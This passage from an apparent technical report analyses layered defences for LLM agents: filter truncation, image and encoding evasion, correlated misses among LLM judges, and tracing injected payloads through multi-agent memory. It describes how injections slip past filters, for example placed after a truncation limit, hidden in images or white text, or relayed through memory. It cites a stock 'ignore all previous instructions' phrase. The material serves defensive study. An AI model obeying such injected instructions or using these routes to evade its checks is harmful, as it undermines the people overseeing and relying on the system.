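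Jana and Shmatikov used five simple viruses and changed only the metadata around the malicious code. An attack succeeded if the scanner detected the virus in the original file but missed it in the altered one, and the recipient's software could still process the altered file. They found 45 attacks that worked and tried them on 36 scanners. Every scanner was vulnerable to some of them.

Each attack evaded between 1 and 35 of the 36 scanners. (According to the paper's text, some attacks evaded all 36, but its list of results shows no more than 35 for any one attack.) Three attacks also got past Gmail's scanner, although the researchers didn't know which product Google was using.

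A better parser, the part of a program that works out a file's structure, would stop individual attacks. Jana and Shmatikov doubt that it could make scanners and applications read every file the same way, because many format specifications are incomplete and each program has its own way of coping with damaged files. A scanner can't reject every irregular file either, because up to 68% of Windows program files in circulation depart from the official format, according to a finding they cite. Running several scanners helps against attacks that fool only one, but an attacker can combine several tricks in a single file.

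They prefer to have the recipient's own software parse the file, with few privileges in case the file attacks the parser, and to scan the result before the rest of the program uses it. They didn't build this, but one of their experiments supports it. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, detected an infected file once an archive program had unpacked it to disk, even though the archive was malformed. It missed an infected Word document in the same folder because OpenOffice unpacks such documents in its own memory, which ClamAV couldn't inspect.

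### Long inputs

In language-model pipelines, the simplest version of this mismatch comes from length. A text classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it may truncate a long document before the classifier checks it, while the model in the next stage reads the whole document.

Suppose the shop's filter reads the first 4,000 characters of a 40,000-character supplier contract and misses 5% of the payloads in the text it reads. If payloads are equally likely to appear anywhere, the filter receives a tenth of them and catches 9.5% of the total, so its miss rate on these contracts is 90.5%. An attacker who learns about the limit will put the payload after the first 4,000 characters, and the miss rate will rise to 100%.

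The team could check the contract in ten pieces, overlapping them so that no payload is split between two pieces. But if each piece has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the filter will block about 22% of harmless contracts (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

Google DeepMind's probes had a different problem with long prompts, because they did receive the whole text. A team that finds a high miss rate on long documents needs to know which problem it has, because a better classifier won't catch text it never receives.

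### Images and files

*Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yeo and Choi, 2025) describes a small pipeline in which a text filter and a model read different things. A program collected the text of a test web page, and the filter removed hidden comments and some well-known attack phrases by matching patterns. The program then cut the text to 4,000 characters and sent it to one of eight models to summarise. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3, could also receive an image, which the filter could not read.

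Injections in web pages or files succeeded against four of the eight models. GPT-4o also followed the injection in an image. Claude 3 resisted the injection as a direct message and in outside content, but the image version partly worked. The study counts an injection as partly successful when the model acknowledges or begins to process the request without giving the forbidden content.

These results are weak evidence. Both image-reading models are old, and Yeo and Choi reconstructed some outcomes from incomplete logs and call their success rates indicative. The abstract says the models ran without any added sanitisation, which contradicts the paper's description of the filter. The paper also doesn't report how many injections the filter removed, so readers can't compare its miss rates for text and images.

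The filter isn't designed to check images, so it misses every injection that arrives as one. Researchers need to measure how often models obey these injections, and whether they do so more often than when the same words arrive as text. Claude 3's results suggest that they may, but those results come from only one model.

The pipeline did handle length safely. The program cut the text before the model read it, so the model never received a passage that the filter hadn't. Cutting a document loses information, but it lets unchecked text through only if the model later reads the part that was cut.

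A human reviewer can also miss text that the next stage reads. If a delivery note contains a line in white type on a white background, an employee reviewing the refund sees nothing odd on the page, but a worker that reads the extracted text receives the full line.

### Languages and encodings

A filter and a planner can also receive the same characters but differ in how well they can interpret them. Filters that run on every message have to be fast, so they tend to be small models or lists of patterns. The planner behind them is usually a larger model that can handle more languages. If the developers trained and tested the filter mostly in English, its 5% miss rate is weak evidence of how much it misses in Polish. The same applies to text in an encoding that the planner can decode but the filter can't, and to code words like those that attackers used against Anthropic's reply classifier.

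A disguise works only if the planner can still read it. The disguises used against Anthropic's classifiers also made Claude's answers worse, which helps the defender somewhat when the attacker wants help with difficult chemistry. A demand for a refund is so simple that disguising it would probably weaken the attack very little.

A team can measure this by borrowing the older experiments' design. It would take payloads that the filter catches in plain English, translate or encode them, and confirm separately that the planner can still interpret them. Otherwise, some of the filter's "misses" would be harmless gibberish. The team would also need to run each payload through the planner several times, since a language model may follow an instruction on one run and not on the next.

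### Changes after the check

The worker's summary of the delivery note changed the text after it had been checked, turning a hidden line into a plain statement that head office had approved the refund. Translation can also change text after a check. If the filter reads a customer's Polish message and the planner reads an English translation, the planner acts on unchecked text. The same happens if the filter reads the translation and the planner reads the original.

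Transcribing speech and extracting text from images also create new text, as does a filter like Yeo and Choi's, which deletes suspicious phrases and passes on the rest. Deleting a phrase joins the words on either side of it, which can form a new phrase that the filter would have deleted if it had been in the original. The filter can run repeatedly until it finds nothing more to delete. Blocking the whole message is simpler, but it also blocks honest customers whose messages happen to contain a suspicious phrase.

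### Which remedies carry over

The analogy with older software has a weakness. Packets, database commands and files have grammars, so two programs can in principle agree exactly on what an input means. English has no such grammar, and the shop needs to know whether the planner will treat a sentence as an instruction.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because the scanners failed on file formats that had specifications. I think the more important difference is that a conventional parser produces a result that another program can inspect. Jana and Shmatikov's remedy depends on that, and a language model produces no equivalent record of how it interpreted a document.

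Probes are the nearest substitute because they work on the model's internal representations of the text. However, a probe detects only patterns like those in its training data, so it offers much less certainty than a parser's output.

Sharing a parser works in conventional software. ClamAV resisted two of the attacks on compressed files because it used much the same decompression code as the program that opened the files. The shop could use one model as both filter and worker, so that both stages could read the same languages, encodings and images. But the two stages would have different instructions, so the model might let a sentence through as the filter and then obey it as the worker.

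Checking the final form of the input also works well for LLM agents. The filter should run on exactly what the model will receive, after the software has unpacked, decoded, translated and cut the input. If the model receives images, the filter has to read images too. The shop could avoid this by extracting the text and discarding the image, but then the worker couldn't look at a photograph of a cracked kettle.

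Normalising input before checking it works for everything below the level of meaning, such as file formats, look-alike letters and invisible characters. The model has to receive the normalised version, as the host does in Handley and colleagues' design. If the filter normalises only its own copy and forwards the original, the filter and the model still read different things. Normalising will also break some legitimate uses, as it broke traceroute in that design, perhaps by replacing a letter in a customer's name.

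No procedure reduces all messages with the same meaning to one standard wording, and an attacker can reword the same demand endlessly. The shop could ask a model to restate each message in plain words, but that model would also be exposed to the attack, and restating a false claim about head office would not correct it.

Trying every possible reading soon becomes impractical, as it did for network monitors. With ten possible encodings nested three deep, a filter must examine 10³ = 1,000 versions of each message. Refusing text that is still unreadable after one or two attempts to decode it takes far less computing, and is practical if honest customers rarely send such text.

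Checking again after each change also applies here. For the memory, this means checking notes both when the worker writes them and when the planner reads them. Each repeated check adds delay and false alarms, so repeating it makes most sense after changes that affect what the check looks for. Repeating the check can't help once a change has removed every sign of the attack, as the worker's summary did.

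The planner's tool calls do follow a formal grammar. A refund request consists of an order number and an amount, and a check can parse it with the same code the refund step uses, so both will read the same values. The check can then confirm that the order exists and that the customer paid at least that amount for it, whatever language or file format the original message was in.

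## Measurements of whether layers miss the same attacks

Most of the calculations so far assume that checks err independently. The errors of real checks usually fall between independence and complete overlap. Two studies from 2026 measured how much they overlap, one for checks that vet an agent's actions and the other for safeguards around a chatbot.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose two layers read the same attacks and miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. The share that both miss, the joint miss rate, is

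$$P_{\text{joint}} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term, $p_1p_2$, is the share of attacks that both layers would miss if their errors were independent. The correlation $\rho$ is between the two layers' scores, where a layer's score for each attack is 1 if it misses the attack and 0 if it catches it. The square root is the product of the two scores' standard deviations, and multiplying $\rho$ by it converts the correlation into a share of attacks. If $\rho$ is above zero, the layers have correlated misses, so they let through the same attacks more often than they would if their errors were independent.

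For two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. Even a weak correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 1.9%, nearly double the 1% that independence predicts. With $\rho = 0.4$ it is 4.6%. The relative increase is larger for better filters. If each missed only 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the joint miss rate from 0.01% to about 0.11%, or roughly elevenfold.

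The formula is an identity, so it holds for any two layers that read the same inputs. Anyone who multiplies two miss rates assumes that $\rho = 0$, usually without saying so. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, cite one guide that recommends stacking defences because their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated, but found no measurements behind this kind of advice.

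A team can't estimate $\rho$ from ordinary logs if the filters run one after the other, because the second filter never receives what the first one blocked. The team has to run both filters on every test attack.

### Why hard attacks get past several checks

Engineers met this problem decades ago when they had separate teams write several versions of the same safety-critical program. If each version failed on one demand in a thousand and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on only one demand in a million. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the evidence and concluded that the assumption of independent failures was indefensible. They also complained that people used "independent" to describe the teams, the programs and the failures, although the word has a precise statistical meaning only for the failures.

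Separate teams don't need to share code, or even a mistake, for their programs to fail together. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attacks are easy and the first filter misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard and it misses 19%. Its average miss rate is 10%. A second filter has the same strengths and weaknesses, and on any particular attack the two err independently. Together they miss

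$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01^2 + 0.19^2) = 1.81\%$$

of attacks, not 1%. An attack that gets past the first filter is probably a hard one, so the second filter is more likely than usual to miss it.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this reasoning to a pair of intrusion detectors, A and B. They write $\theta_A(x)$ for the probability that detector A misses a particular attack $x$, and $Q_A$ for the average of that probability over all the attacks that arrive. If the detectors err independently on each particular attack, then

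$$P_{\text{joint}} = Q_AQ_B + \operatorname{cov}_x\bigl(\theta_A(x), \theta_B(x)\bigr).$$

The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well.

Eckhardt and Lee published the original result about separately written programs in 1985. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that teams deliberately build by different methods, and showed that using different methods makes several versions less likely to fail together. In principle, it can even make their failures negatively correlated. If the attacks that are hard for the first filter in the example were easy for the second, and vice versa, the pair would miss 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.19% of attacks, about a fifth of the rate expected if their misses were independent.

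Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer of a defence for how well it stops the attacks most likely to get past the others. The two detectors with the best individual scores may catch fewer attacks together than two weaker ones that miss different attacks. To compare pairs, a team needs each detector's miss rate for each type of attack, but most published tests of detectors at the time gave only averages.

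The same approach justifies the earlier calculation, which multiplied the shop's miss rates within each payload class and then added up the results. Multiplying within a class is safe if at least one filter is about equally likely to miss every attack in that class. If a class mixes plain demands with heavily disguised ones, the calculation will underestimate how many attacks get past all the filters.

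A second layer can still be useful when its failures are correlated with those of the first. In experiments with several versions of a program, the versions' failures were strongly correlated, but systems that combined them were on average much more reliable than single versions.

### Rules and language-model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) measured the correlation for five checks that read an agent's proposed action, such as a command to delete a database, just before the agent carries it out. One check was a program that compares the text of the action with 174 fixed patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

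Every check read the same 1,119 actions, of which 560 carried a label saying that a check should block them. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks. Two pairs illustrate the main result:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

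Claude Opus let 59 dangerous actions through. Claude Haiku caught 30 of them and the rules caught 52, although the rules missed more actions than Haiku when each worked alone. By the formula above, the correlation between misses is about 0.43 for Opus and Haiku, and very slightly below zero for Opus and the rules.

Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of layers, which is the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate if each missed attacks at the pair's typical rate. The typical rate is the geometric mean $g$, which for two layers is $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. The equivalent number is

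$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}.$$

For the rules and Opus, $g$ is 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so $n$ = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119, or about 2.06. Together they miss about as many attacks as two independent layers would. For Haiku and Opus, $g$ is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so $n$ is about 1.31, which means the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer.

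Other pairs followed the same pattern. The rules paired with any one judge were equivalent to between 1.80 and 2.13 layers, and any two judges to between 1.21 and 1.57. All three Claude judges together were equivalent to about 1.5 layers.

The measure can overstate the benefit of combining two layers when one of them is poor. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 50%, including every attack that the better one misses. The poor layer adds nothing, but the formula gives 1.54 layers. Yang therefore also reports the lowest value each result could have taken. For the rules and Opus this was 1.06, so their result of 2.06 doesn't come from a difference in accuracy.

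### Judges from different vendors

A team that wants its layers to fail on different attacks might buy models from different companies, as the shop did with its second intake filter. To test whether this helps, Yang also ran a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions. Pairing it with each of the other four judges was equivalent to having 1.31 to 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. Yang concludes that using a different vendor brought no clear advantage.

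That result covers general-purpose chat models that all received similar instructions. Yang didn't test a smaller classifier trained for the job, which might have different weaknesses.

It is hard to tell why the judges' misses overlap so much. Yang estimated how much of the excess overlap came from some actions being hard to judge, using the other checks' errors as a measure of difficulty. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which checks the measure included and what counted as a miss. The rest might come from similarities between the models or from aspects of difficulty that the other checks' errors didn't capture.

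Yang planned a formal test of whether the rules' misses were close enough to independent of each judge's, and none of the four rule-judge pairs passed. The data show no sign of correlation but are too sparse to rule out a moderate amount.

### When asking a person counts as a catch

Each check could return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A review verdict passes the action to a person, and a researcher has to decide whether that counts as a catch. The figures so far include review verdicts as catches.

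GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other check. If those responses count as catches, it missed only 1.4% of dangerous actions and was the most accurate judge. Its miss rate rises to 9.8% if they count as misses, which is close to the 10.5% that Haiku and Opus each had when "review" counted as a catch.

Yang lists five conclusions that reversed when the count changed, and each time the lenient count favoured GPT-5.5. Besides its own accuracy, they concerned:

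- its correlation with the other judges, which had looked unusually low;
- its value as a fourth judge alongside the three Claude models, where 8 of the 21 dangerous actions it seemed to add were referrals to a person;
- the apparent advantage of pairing it with a judge from another vendor, which fell by half;
- a comparison of stacks that contain the rules with stacks of two judges, which was statistically significant in 6 of 12 cases under the lenient count and in all 12 under the strict one.

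Some of these are changes of degree, so "reversed" is a strong word for them. But the change in GPT-5.5's ranking alone could affect which model a team buys.

The main difference between rules and judges remained under the strict count. The rules combined with one judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09 layers, and two judges together to between 1.22 and 1.44.

Which count is right depends on the system. A referral stops the payment for the moment if the shop's staff examine every referred refund before any money moves, though they may still approve a false claim. It stops nothing if nobody reads the queue and the software pays after an hour. Yang had no human reviewers to measure, and recommends that researchers report results both ways.

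### What a layer adds to the others

Developers usually report how well a check does on its own. Yang tested whether that figure predicts how much the check adds to an existing stack, using each of the four possible groups of three judges as the starting stack. For each group, Yang took the dangerous actions that got past all three judges and counted how many an extra check would catch. Yang counted referrals as misses.

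The rules caught 17 to 28 of them, depending on the group. The remaining judge caught 0 to 13, although its average accuracy was similar to that of the rules.

Yang then added a pack of extra rules for cloud services. The rule layer's own miss rate fell by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%, but all four stacks let through as many dangerous actions as before, because the judges were already catching the actions the pack newly caught. A team that measured only the rule layer would have reported an improvement that made no difference to the full stack.

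This is one pack, and most of its new catches came from a single set of actions. Extra rules could still help a lot with something the judges find difficult.

A very crude check can also catch a few dangerous actions that other layers miss. Yang tried a list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. For each group of judges, the list caught two or three actions that the group had missed, which was more than the cloud pack had added but far fewer than the main rules had.

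### Independent but often wrong

The rules missed an average of 13.4% of dangerous actions, but the rate varied widely among the three sets of actions. The developers had tuned the rules on one set and, for another, had added a rule whenever an action showed that one was missing. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two sets. They missed 46 of 87 (52.9%) in the third set, which covers cloud accounts, software build systems and similar areas.

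A layer that misses half of all attacks also misses about half of the attacks the other layer misses, even if their errors are independent. So a pair can score close to two equivalent layers and still protect a system poorly. The shop's team should read the equivalent number together with the joint miss rate, measured on attacks like the ones it expects.

Yang wrote the earlier reports on this rule system, and all three sets come from the same project, so results from other sources deserve extra weight. Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on risky shell commands from RedCode-Exec, which another team collected. Every check missed most of the 558 commands that all of them judged. The misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence, and the misses of two judges overlapped more.

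The main results may therefore show near-independence partly because the developers had fitted rules to similar actions. An attacker who knew the patterns could also write an action that matches none of them, and Yang warns against reading a score near 2 as protection against such an attacker.

### Safeguards under adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, from August 2026, does include adaptive attackers. It concerns jailbreaks rather than agents' actions. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak:

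- two filters that look for unusual text;
- a separate guard model that classifies prompts and replies;
- two probes that read the chatbot's internal activations at different depths;
- an added instruction that encourages refusals;
- a method that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

An automated search tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. It was given the identity of the safeguard it faced and kept changing its prompts accordingly. The researchers ran the search three times against each safeguard, with different random choices each time.

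Attacks like these create a problem for the formula because the prompt that gets past one safeguard may differ from the one that gets past another. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities that people tend to treat as one.

Vulnerability by request measures whether an attacker can get the same harmful request past each of two safeguards when free to word it differently for each. Failure on the same prompt measures whether the same wording gets past both. The joint-miss formula applies only to this second quantity. The success rate against the assembled stack measures how often an attacker succeeds when all the safeguards run together, which is what someone deploying them most needs to know.

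None of these measurements can replace another. For the same request, a fluent wording may get past a gibberish filter but be blocked by the guard model, while a clumsier wording may get past the guard model but be blocked by the filter. Each safeguard is then vulnerable on that request, even though no wording found so far gets past both.

### A control with no safeguards

The request-level correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence that these safeguards tend to miss the same attacks.

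As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the search repeatedly against the chatbot with no safeguards and compared which requests succeeded on each run. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above this, and the correlation varied by much more than that from one pair of control runs to another. Most of the apparent shared weakness arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for these differences in difficulty removed 71% of the correlation.

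The safeguards aren't independent, since their correlation is 0.6, but the study found no evidence that any two were correlated for reasons other than the difficulty of the requests. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown that differences in input difficulty can make independently developed programs fail together.

The guard model's correlations with the others were near zero, but only because it blocked almost everything, which left too few failures to correlate.

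Testing the safeguards on identical prompts produced another misleading result. Two safeguards that work in different ways had a correlation of exactly 1.000 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. The chatbot's own reply determined every result, so the correlation gave no evidence about how the safeguards detect attacks. The researchers recommend including a run with no safeguard in every such comparison, which would reveal this problem immediately.

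Conversely, a high block rate can mean that the attacks were weak. On Llama-2, a chatbot that refuses more readily, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but made almost no difference to the results, because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway.

### The assembled stack

With all seven safeguards running, attackers succeeded on 2.3% of attempts. The guard model alone allowed 3.0%, which left too few successes to measure what the other six safeguards added.

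Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed the guard model and attacked the other six safeguards together. They predicted a success rate of 47.3%, the share of requests that had got past all six in separate tests. The actual rate was 57.3%. The best single safeguard let 64.7% through, so using all six lowered the rate by about 7 percentage points, less than half of the predicted reduction.

The researchers attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards. Much of it could simply come from the randomness of the attack. A request that fails on one run may succeed on the next, but the prediction counts a request as blocked if it failed on any of the six runs. The control makes it possible to estimate the effect. Against the unprotected chatbot, a run succeeds on about 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only

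$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 67\%$$

of them. That leaves a gap of 7 points with no safeguards present. The gaps that the study found for pairs of safeguards were 7 to 9 points, and combining six runs would lower the prediction further.

Whatever the cause, the prediction was too low wherever there were enough successes to test it. Attackers can also retry against a real system, so separate tests give a best case for the defender rather than a forecast.

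Even the guard model's result depended on the attacker. The researchers repeated the tests with an attack in which a language model rewrites its own prompts after reading the chatbot's replies. This attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the original search and did worse against every safeguard except the guard model, where it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original search. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite earlier research in which staged attacks succeeded against a pipeline of safeguards.

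### False refusals across a stack

Correlated errors make a second layer less useful against attacks, but they also reduce false alarms. Any one layer can block an honest message, so two filters that each flag 2.5% of honest messages block about 4.9% between them if their errors are independent, and only 2.5% if their errors coincide.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. At least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60% of the prompts. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 81%, so the safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts.

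The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that the chatbot had answered when each safeguard was used alone. These extra refusals are much better evidence of interactions between safeguards than the attack results are, because no search was involved and the figures were identical in all three runs. Two of the safeguards, the added instruction and the majority vote, change how the chatbot generates its reply instead of only deciding whether to block it, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

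On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, also chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, the stack refused 398. Ordinary customers would be refused less often, because most don't write anything that resembles a harmful request. But a team that adds up the false alarms of separately tested checks may badly underestimate how many people the full system will refuse.

### Why the results differ

Yang found almost no correlation for one kind of pair, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found substantial correlation for nearly all pairs that didn't include the guard model. These findings are compatible because the studies differ in several ways that affect the measured correlation.

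Yang's checks search the text of a finished action for patterns such as a deletion command. Many dangerous commands have a recognisable form whatever the agent's reason for running them, so the checks can catch some that a judge's own reasoning leads it to allow. Jailbreaks have no such fixed form, so the chatbot study's filters for odd text had almost nothing to match once the search was producing fluent English.

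The attacks also differ. Yang used a fixed collection, so patterns that caught an attack once would keep catching it. An adaptive attacker would stop using actions that match the patterns, and the rules' low correlation with the judges would then help much less. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attackers adapted to each safeguard, but the main correlations in their study describe requests rather than identical prompts, so they can't be used in the joint-miss formula.

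Yang says the results for pairs of judges match those in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's work, which reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75. The current version has different figures and adds the control of 0.620. Yang's study has no equivalent control because it didn't involve repeated attacks on a model. Yang's attempt to separate out difficulty was inconclusive.

Both studies test layers that try to detect the same attacks. Neither includes a stage like the shop's refund step, which by design does not check its input. Such a stage misses every injection, so $p_2 = 1$ in the formula. The square root is then zero, so there is no correlation to measure and the joint miss rate equals $p_1$, the miss rate of the earlier check. For an attack that the earlier check never receives, $p_1$ is also 1.

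The studies also didn't test what happens to content as it passes through an agent. Yang gave every check the same text, which no worker had summarised and no memory had stored. Neither study tested a later check that its developers had loosened or trained assuming that an earlier one would remove most attacks. A low correlation between two checks in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence about a system in which one depends on the other.

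## Experiments that follow an attack through the stages

Suppose the shop's team sends its agent 100 test attacks and none leads to a false refund. The intake filter may have blocked them all. Or the worker may have left the payloads out of its summaries, the planner may have read them and ignored them, or the company that hosts the model may have blocked them with its own filter. The attack success rate is 0% in each case, but the protection comes from a different place. If the worker's summaries were stopping the attacks, switching to a cheaper worker could let them through even though nobody had changed any of the checks.

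To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record where each attack stops. This matters more as attacks involve more stages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known incidents by date and describes a shift from exploits with two or three stages in 2023 to campaigns with five.

### A marker in every payload

Haochuan Kevin Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique random code into each payload and searched for it at every step. The main test used two agents. The first opened a web page that contained the attack and wrote a summary to a shared memory, and the second read the memory and sent a report. Wang recorded how far the code travelled:

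- exposed, if it appeared in anything a tool returned;
- persisted, if the first agent wrote it to memory;
- relayed, if the second agent read it there;
- executed, if it appeared in anything an agent sent out.

The study has 950 runs. Of these, 764 used text (256 of them without an attack, as controls), and the other 186 were a pilot, mostly with PDFs. These were the results for attacks that had to pass from one agent to the other:

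| Model in both roles | Runs | Persisted | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Every model read the code on the page. Once the code was in memory, the second agent always acted on it. The models therefore differed only at the step where the first agent wrote its summary, which nobody had designed as a check.

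### Why some summaries stopped the attack

Wang didn't isolate the cause but lists the models' training, their instructions and the design of the tools as candidates. I can think of two explanations. The Claude models may have recognised the injected command and left it out on purpose, or they may have just summarised what the page was about. In the second case, an attacker could get through by making the payload part of the page's subject. The payloads were undisguised commands, which are probably the easiest kind for a summary to omit.

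A marker can be used to trace an attack only while it remains in the text. If the shop's worker drops the code from a delivery note but still writes the false claim "Refund approved in advance by head office", the attack is counted as stopped. Wang describes the Claude summaries as clean, but the attacks were commands to send an email, which are a poor test of what happens to false facts.

The pilot suggests that wording may matter. When GPT-4o-mini filled both roles, the code from a visible passage in a PDF reached the second agent in all three runs, but the second agent never acted on it. When DeepSeek wrote the memory instead, GPT-4o-mini acted on the code in all three runs. Wang suggests that DeepSeek had copied the command word for word, while GPT-4o-mini had weakened it by paraphrasing. This explanation is a guess worth testing, since each setup had only three runs.

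Wang also draws a stronger conclusion from the pilot, that Claude protects a pipeline when it writes to memory but not when it reads from it. Claude Haiku executed the attack in two of three runs when it read notes written by GPT-4o-mini. A larger test gives reason to doubt this conclusion, because Haiku read poisoned notes that Wang had planted in memory and acted on none of them in 20 runs. The definition of "executed" is also loose. The second agent's job was to report what the memory contained, so a run would count as executed even if the agent had only copied the code into its report to the right person.

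### One model, several routes

DeepSeek's overall attack success rate was 25%, but no single kind of attack succeeded at close to that rate. None of the 24 attacks planted in memory worked, so a team that tested only those would have called the model safe. All 8 attacks that arrived in a tool result succeeded, as did all 8 in the relay test. A fourth kind, which told the model to raise its own permissions first, succeeded once in 28 runs. The overall rate depends on how many runs of each kind Wang did, and with equal numbers it would have been about 51%.

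Wang then tried a keyword filter on writes to memory, a second model that examined outgoing requests, delimiters around tool results, and all of these together. None of them prevented any attacks on GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek in the tool-result and relay tests. Wang argues that each defence guards a different route from the one the attack took. This is convincing for the second model, which read what the agent sent out, while the attack came in. But it doesn't explain why the keyword filter failed, because the relay test sends the attack through the step that filter guards. The same filter prevented all 12 attacks in the PDF pilot, and Wang doesn't reconcile the two results.

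Checking that the agent had completed its task wouldn't have caught the attack either, because a compromised agent typically sent the proper report to the supervisor and then a second one to the attacker. GPT-4o-mini usually followed the injected instructions on its next step, whereas DeepSeek sometimes finished the whole legitimate task first and followed them as many as 12 steps later. Wang measured how far each action strayed from the wording of the task, but the distance jumped only at the harmful action itself, too late to prevent it.

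The paper's results call for some caution. It has a single author, and all the tasks involve summarising something and emailing it. A temperature of 0 makes a model's replies to the same input nearly identical, so repeated runs of one attack provide less evidence than the same number of different attacks. Some counts are also inconsistent. The results by type of attack add up to 412 undefended attacks rather than the stated 428, and Wang checked 22 successful attacks by hand although the same results list 49. These problems do not undermine the contrast between 0 of 40 and 16 of 16, but they make the smaller differences hard to trust.

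### Crediting a layer with each block

A marker shows where an attack stopped, but several things at that point could have stopped it. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which one did. In their system, a planner divides a question among three workers, which can use a tool and a memory. A separate verifier model scores the workers' answers, and a final model combines them. An attack counts as successful if a harmless marker appears in the final answer.

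ChannelGuard is also the name of their defence, a small check that they call a gate and place at six handoffs. The gate splits a text $t$ into sentences and compares each one with 20 stored attack phrases, such as a demand to ignore all previous instructions. It converts sentences and phrases into lists of numbers, arranged so that similar meanings point in similar directions, and takes the closest match:

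$$\text{risk}(t) = \max_{s,\,b}\ \cos\bigl(\mathbf{e}(s), \mathbf{e}(b)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is a sentence of the text, $b$ a stored phrase, and $\mathbf{e}$ the conversion. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide. The gate blocks the text if the risk is at least 0.60. Between 0.42 and 0.60 it passes on only the first two sentences, and below that it passes everything.

The researchers ran 90 attacks on each of five models, 30 through a tool result and 60 through stored notes, with and without the gates. After each run, software assigned the outcome to a gate, to the provider's filter or, if neither had acted, to the model:

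| Model | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud | provider's filter 54, model 36 | gates 32, provider's filter 22, model 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | model 90 | gates 36, model 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | model 90 | gates 50, model 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | model 84, succeeded 6 | gates 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | model 90 | gates 90 |

The success rates in the first column are all near zero, but for different reasons. Azure's filter stopped more than half of the attacks on GPT-5, so the rates alone are not enough to conclude that GPT-5 and Llama are equally resistant.

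The "model" category also includes runs that ended in a refusal after the verifier, which was always Claude Sonnet 4.5, had flagged a worker's answer as unsafe. Such runs account for 22 of Llama's 90 and 59 of Qwen's 84. A team that copied the Qwen system without the verifier could have much less protection than the table indicates.

Llama's system stopped all 90 attacks even without the gates, so adding the gates prevented no additional attacks. The last row attributes stopped attacks on Llama to the gates only because they acted earlier. On Qwen, the gates prevented six attacks.

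### Borrowed safety

Hossain and colleagues use the term "borrowed safety" for protection supplied by a model or cloud provider, such as the protection Azure gave GPT-5. The application doesn't control this protection and can lose it when either changes. They also count a model's own resistance as borrowed, since the team loses it by switching models. Protection that runs in the application's own code is "owned" because the team can inspect it, test it and keep it after a switch.

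The shop has both owned and borrowed defences. Its intake filter is owned if the team runs it. The planner's resistance to injected commands is borrowed, and so is any filter the provider runs, which the team may not know about until it changes providers.

It is harder to say how much protection a team would lose without a provider's filter. The researchers' example changes the model as well as the filter. It moves from GPT-5 on Azure, where 33% of direct attacks in the user's message succeeded, to an open model without a provider's filter, where about 80% did. Azure's filter stopped only 6 of the 30 direct attacks on GPT-5. Even if all six had otherwise succeeded, the rate would have been 16 in 30, or 53%, so the filter can't explain the whole gap. The Claude models ran without a provider's filter and would have made a useful comparison, but the researchers didn't test them on direct attacks.

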